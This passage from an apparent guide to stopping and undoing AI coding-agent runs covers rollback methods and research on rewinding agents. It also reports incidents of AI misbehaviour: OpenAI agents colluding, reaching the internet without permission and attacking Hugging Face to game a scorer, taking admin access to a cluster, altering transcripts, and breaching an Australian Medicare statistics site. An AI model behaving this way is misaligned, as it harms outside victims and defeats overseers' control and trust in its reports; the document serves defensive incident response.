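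For the library upgrades, the company should label every process, token and server with the run's identifier, so that it can find and stop everything with that label. It should stop the job's entire microVM, because processes the agent started may keep running if the company stops only the agent. It should also check each outside service for anything created with the run's credentials, since the agent could have created something without a label.

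### Four ways to undo an action

| Method | What it restores | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a file snapshot | Files in the sandbox, as they were at one moment | Anything outside the sandbox |
| Revert a commit | The code, by adding a commit that cancels the earlier one | Data that the code changed while it was running |
| Take a compensating action | An outside system, by offsetting the first action with a second | What people or programs did in between |
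| Restore a separate backup | Data that the agent deleted or damaged | Good changes made since the backup |

Reverting a commit doesn't stop copies of the code that are already running. If somebody had merged and deployed one of the faulty upgrades, the company would have had to revert the commit and then deploy the corrected code.

Compensating actions work best when the harness prepares for them. For example, it should record which version is running before each staging deployment, because that version may be hard to identify afterwards. Some actions cannot be reversed. If an agent sends an email by mistake, the company can only send a correction.

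A backup helps only if the agent's credentials can't delete it, as PocketOS found when its backups seemed to disappear along with its data. If the last backup is from midnight and the agent deletes a table at 3 a.m., restoring the whole database discards three hours of everybody's work. It is usually better to restore the backup to a separate database and copy back only the missing data.

Files too large to back up casually need the same protection. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season. The report is unconfirmed, but a second copy under separate credentials would protect against that kind of loss, whatever its cause.

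### Rolling back a failed command

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a system that treats each command like a database transaction, which either finishes completely or leaves nothing changed. It runs harmless commands such as `git status` directly and blocks those on a list of destructive commands. For anything else, it copies the project folder before running the command. If the command reports an error, the system restores the folder from the copy. Otherwise it deletes the copy.

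In the tests, the system blocked all 20 attempts at destructive commands and rolled back all 20 failures. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, mostly because the system had to copy a 250 MB project first. The paper reports this as an overhead of 14.5%, but its figures give about 39%. For one of the library upgrades, the added 1.8 seconds matters more than the percentage. If 100 commands triggered a copy, the job would take about three minutes longer.

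The perfect scores are weak evidence about real coding agents. Yan used ten scenarios and a model with about 26 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Even if the 20 attempts in each group were independent, 20 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. They probably weren't, because they all came from the same few scenarios.

More basically, the system rolls back only when a command reports failure. A script that deletes the wrong 48,218 files may finish without an error, and the system would then delete the snapshot that could have restored them. Operators should therefore keep snapshots until the job has passed its release gates. Copying a large project before every command would be slow. As a later improvement, Yan suggests using a file system that can save a snapshot without copying all the files.

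### Rewinding files and context together

Each time the model makes a decision, AgentRewind saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and the state of its working folder at that moment. It keeps these checkpoints for the whole run. If the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores both the context and the files, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

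Suppose an upgrade agent deletes an old refund module at call 80 and finds at call 120 that other code needs it. If the harness rewinds only the context to call 79, the context no longer records the deletion, so the agent writes code that depends on the missing module. Rewinding only the files restores the module, but the deletion is still in the agent's context, so the agent may keep working around the module's absence.

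Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 long engineering tasks, using GPT-5.4:

| Set-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without rewinding the files | 43.9% |
| Without rewinding the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Rewinding the agent's context without also rewinding the files was worse than not rewinding at all. A note about the mistake also matters, because an agent that has forgotten its mistake can easily repeat it.

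In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and then generate a catalogue of image files without changing six deliberately damaged ones. It repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. AgentRewind went back to just before that command, which restored the six files and kept the repairs. An agent that started from scratch after each failure lost the repairs every time, and none of its 26 restarts met all the requirements.

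The gain may be smaller in ordinary use. After each failed submission, the agent received feedback identifying the first requirement it had missed, and few real jobs provide such clear feedback. Zhuang and colleagues also built the benchmark themselves. They set no limit on time or tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how AgentRewind would perform under such limits. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, AgentRewind raised the success rate by only 4.4 percentage points, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

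Rewinding also can't undo outside effects. If an agent deploys to staging at call 150 and then goes back to call 79, the deployment is still there, but the restored context has no record of it. AgentRewind doesn't repeat calls made before the checkpoint, but the agent may deploy again. The harness should therefore use the session log, rather than the agent's note, to list all outside effects since the checkpoint, and add that list to the restored context.

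### Undoing 23 upgrades

When the company's run stops, 23 jobs have finished. Suppose another ten are running but haven't changed anything outside their sandboxes, and seven are still waiting. With five outside effects per finished job, the run has made 23 × 5 = 115. Suppose also that the company had let the jobs send their emails directly instead of saving drafts:

| Effect | Number | What the company can do | What remains |
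|---|---|---|---|
| Staging deployments | 23 | Deploy the previous versions again | Test results from the faulty versions |
| Pull requests | 23 | Close them | Notifications to reviewers |
| Ticket comments | 23 | Delete or correct them | Whatever people did after reading them |
| Pushed branches | 23 | Save copies, then delete them | Results of any builds they started |
| Emails | 23 | Send a correction | The original message |

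The company can reverse or correct 92 of the 115 effects, but the other 23 are emails, which it can't unsend. If the jobs had saved the emails as drafts instead of sending them, somebody could delete them.

The company should undo the deployments first, because colleagues and automated tests are using staging. Before restoring an old version, it should check that staging still runs the job's version, because an automatic rollback would overwrite anything newer that a colleague has deployed. Next, it should close the pull requests so that nobody merges them. Deleting the branches can wait until the investigators have saved copies.

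A script can do most of this, but it needs the same precautions as the original jobs. It should use idempotency keys, record each result, and run on one service before the other 22. The agents that made the mistake shouldn't direct the clean-up, since they may still be wrong about how the library handles amounts.

### How OpenAI found its own agents

OpenAI had several chances to discover what its agents were doing before they attacked Hugging Face. The dates come from its technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

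| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a security evaluation, but on-call staff advise that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Security evaluations resume |
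| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it disclosed the attack on 16 July, after containing it, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack partly because its staff had preserved files containing Hugging Face credentials from an outside account that the agents had used. When OpenAI asked about the credentials, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. If OpenAI's staff had deleted the account's contents immediately, the link would have been harder to find.

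Staff began stopping the evaluations at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

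OpenAI says a main cause was that agents tried to cheat by looking up solutions online, while METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many already had answers but believed the scorer would reject any they hadn't found in the intended way. OpenAI agrees that this belief kept many agents going, and says it was wrong because its scorer didn't check how they found the answers. Both accounts suggest that the agents attacked to get a passing score.

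METR also found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. An investigator should therefore start from a record the agents couldn't change.

The transcripts in METR's investigation were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it noted any important removals there.

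### The 84 days in the Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent read public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI first messaged the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the access. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, so 54 days passed before discovery and another 30 before notification. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI attributes the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts".

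No alert revealed the access when it happened. OpenAI found it during a review of past agent activity started after the Hugging Face incident. But the website had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent got in. A stop condition that counts only refusals by the company's own reviewer would miss this signal, so the proxy should also count refusals from outside services.

The way OpenAI sent the message caused further delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and that staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, when they found it in a daily check. According to Tom's Hardware, the agency alerted the Australian Cyber Security Centre five days after OpenAI's email. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard of the incident only after nine days.

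As soon as it seems likely that one of the upgrade jobs has damaged somebody else's system, the company should contact the owner and send the details later. It can prepare by keeping a direct security contact for every outside service that the jobs may reach. The first message needs only the time, the account used, what the agent appears to have done and whether it has stopped.

### What changed afterwards

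OpenAI has announced clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. It is building a company-wide tool to halt evaluations by workload, agent or task, and is working on automatic shutdown for when on-call staff don't respond. The rapid flag in the September DNS case suggests that detection has improved, but it doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would now tell an outside victim.

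On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six cases. Tom's Hardware notes that the Medicare case wasn't among them, although OpenAI had known about it for a month. OpenAI puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". Delaying public disclosure may be sensible, since early publication can expose an unfixed weakness, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim privately.

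Australia set up a taskforce to review how the government handles such incidents. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the responsible minister also asked for the website's data to be moved to a better-protected platform. On 23 November, the government released almost 100 pages of messages about the case. It plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A small company can't bring in METR for every incident, but it can ask someone who didn't design the run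 to check the findings.

### Deciding when to resume

Resuming a run just because the damaged system works again can be dangerous. Before OpenAI's restart on 7 July, its staff had repaired the service and blocked the known weaknesses, but the people leading the response didn't understand that the agents had been communicating. New unauthorised activity began the day after the restart.

The company should resume the library upgrades only when a named person can confirm that:

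- The investigators know where the mistake about cents came from and have looked for it in all 23 finished jobs.
- A new test catches the mistake, and the company has tried the test on one of the faulty branches.
- The company has accounted for every outside effect, including any that arrived late.
- No process, credential or shared note from the stopped run is still in use.

The ten interrupted jobs should begin again in fresh sandboxes with a corrected description, rather than restart from the old queue, because their agents may have the same misunderstanding in their contexts. The new jobs also need new identifiers. Otherwise their idempotency keys would match the old ones, and a service could treat a new ticket comment as a repeat and return the old result without posting anything.

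The company should run one job first, while someone watches it. If its charges are correct on staging, the company can release the rest in small groups and check the amounts after each group.
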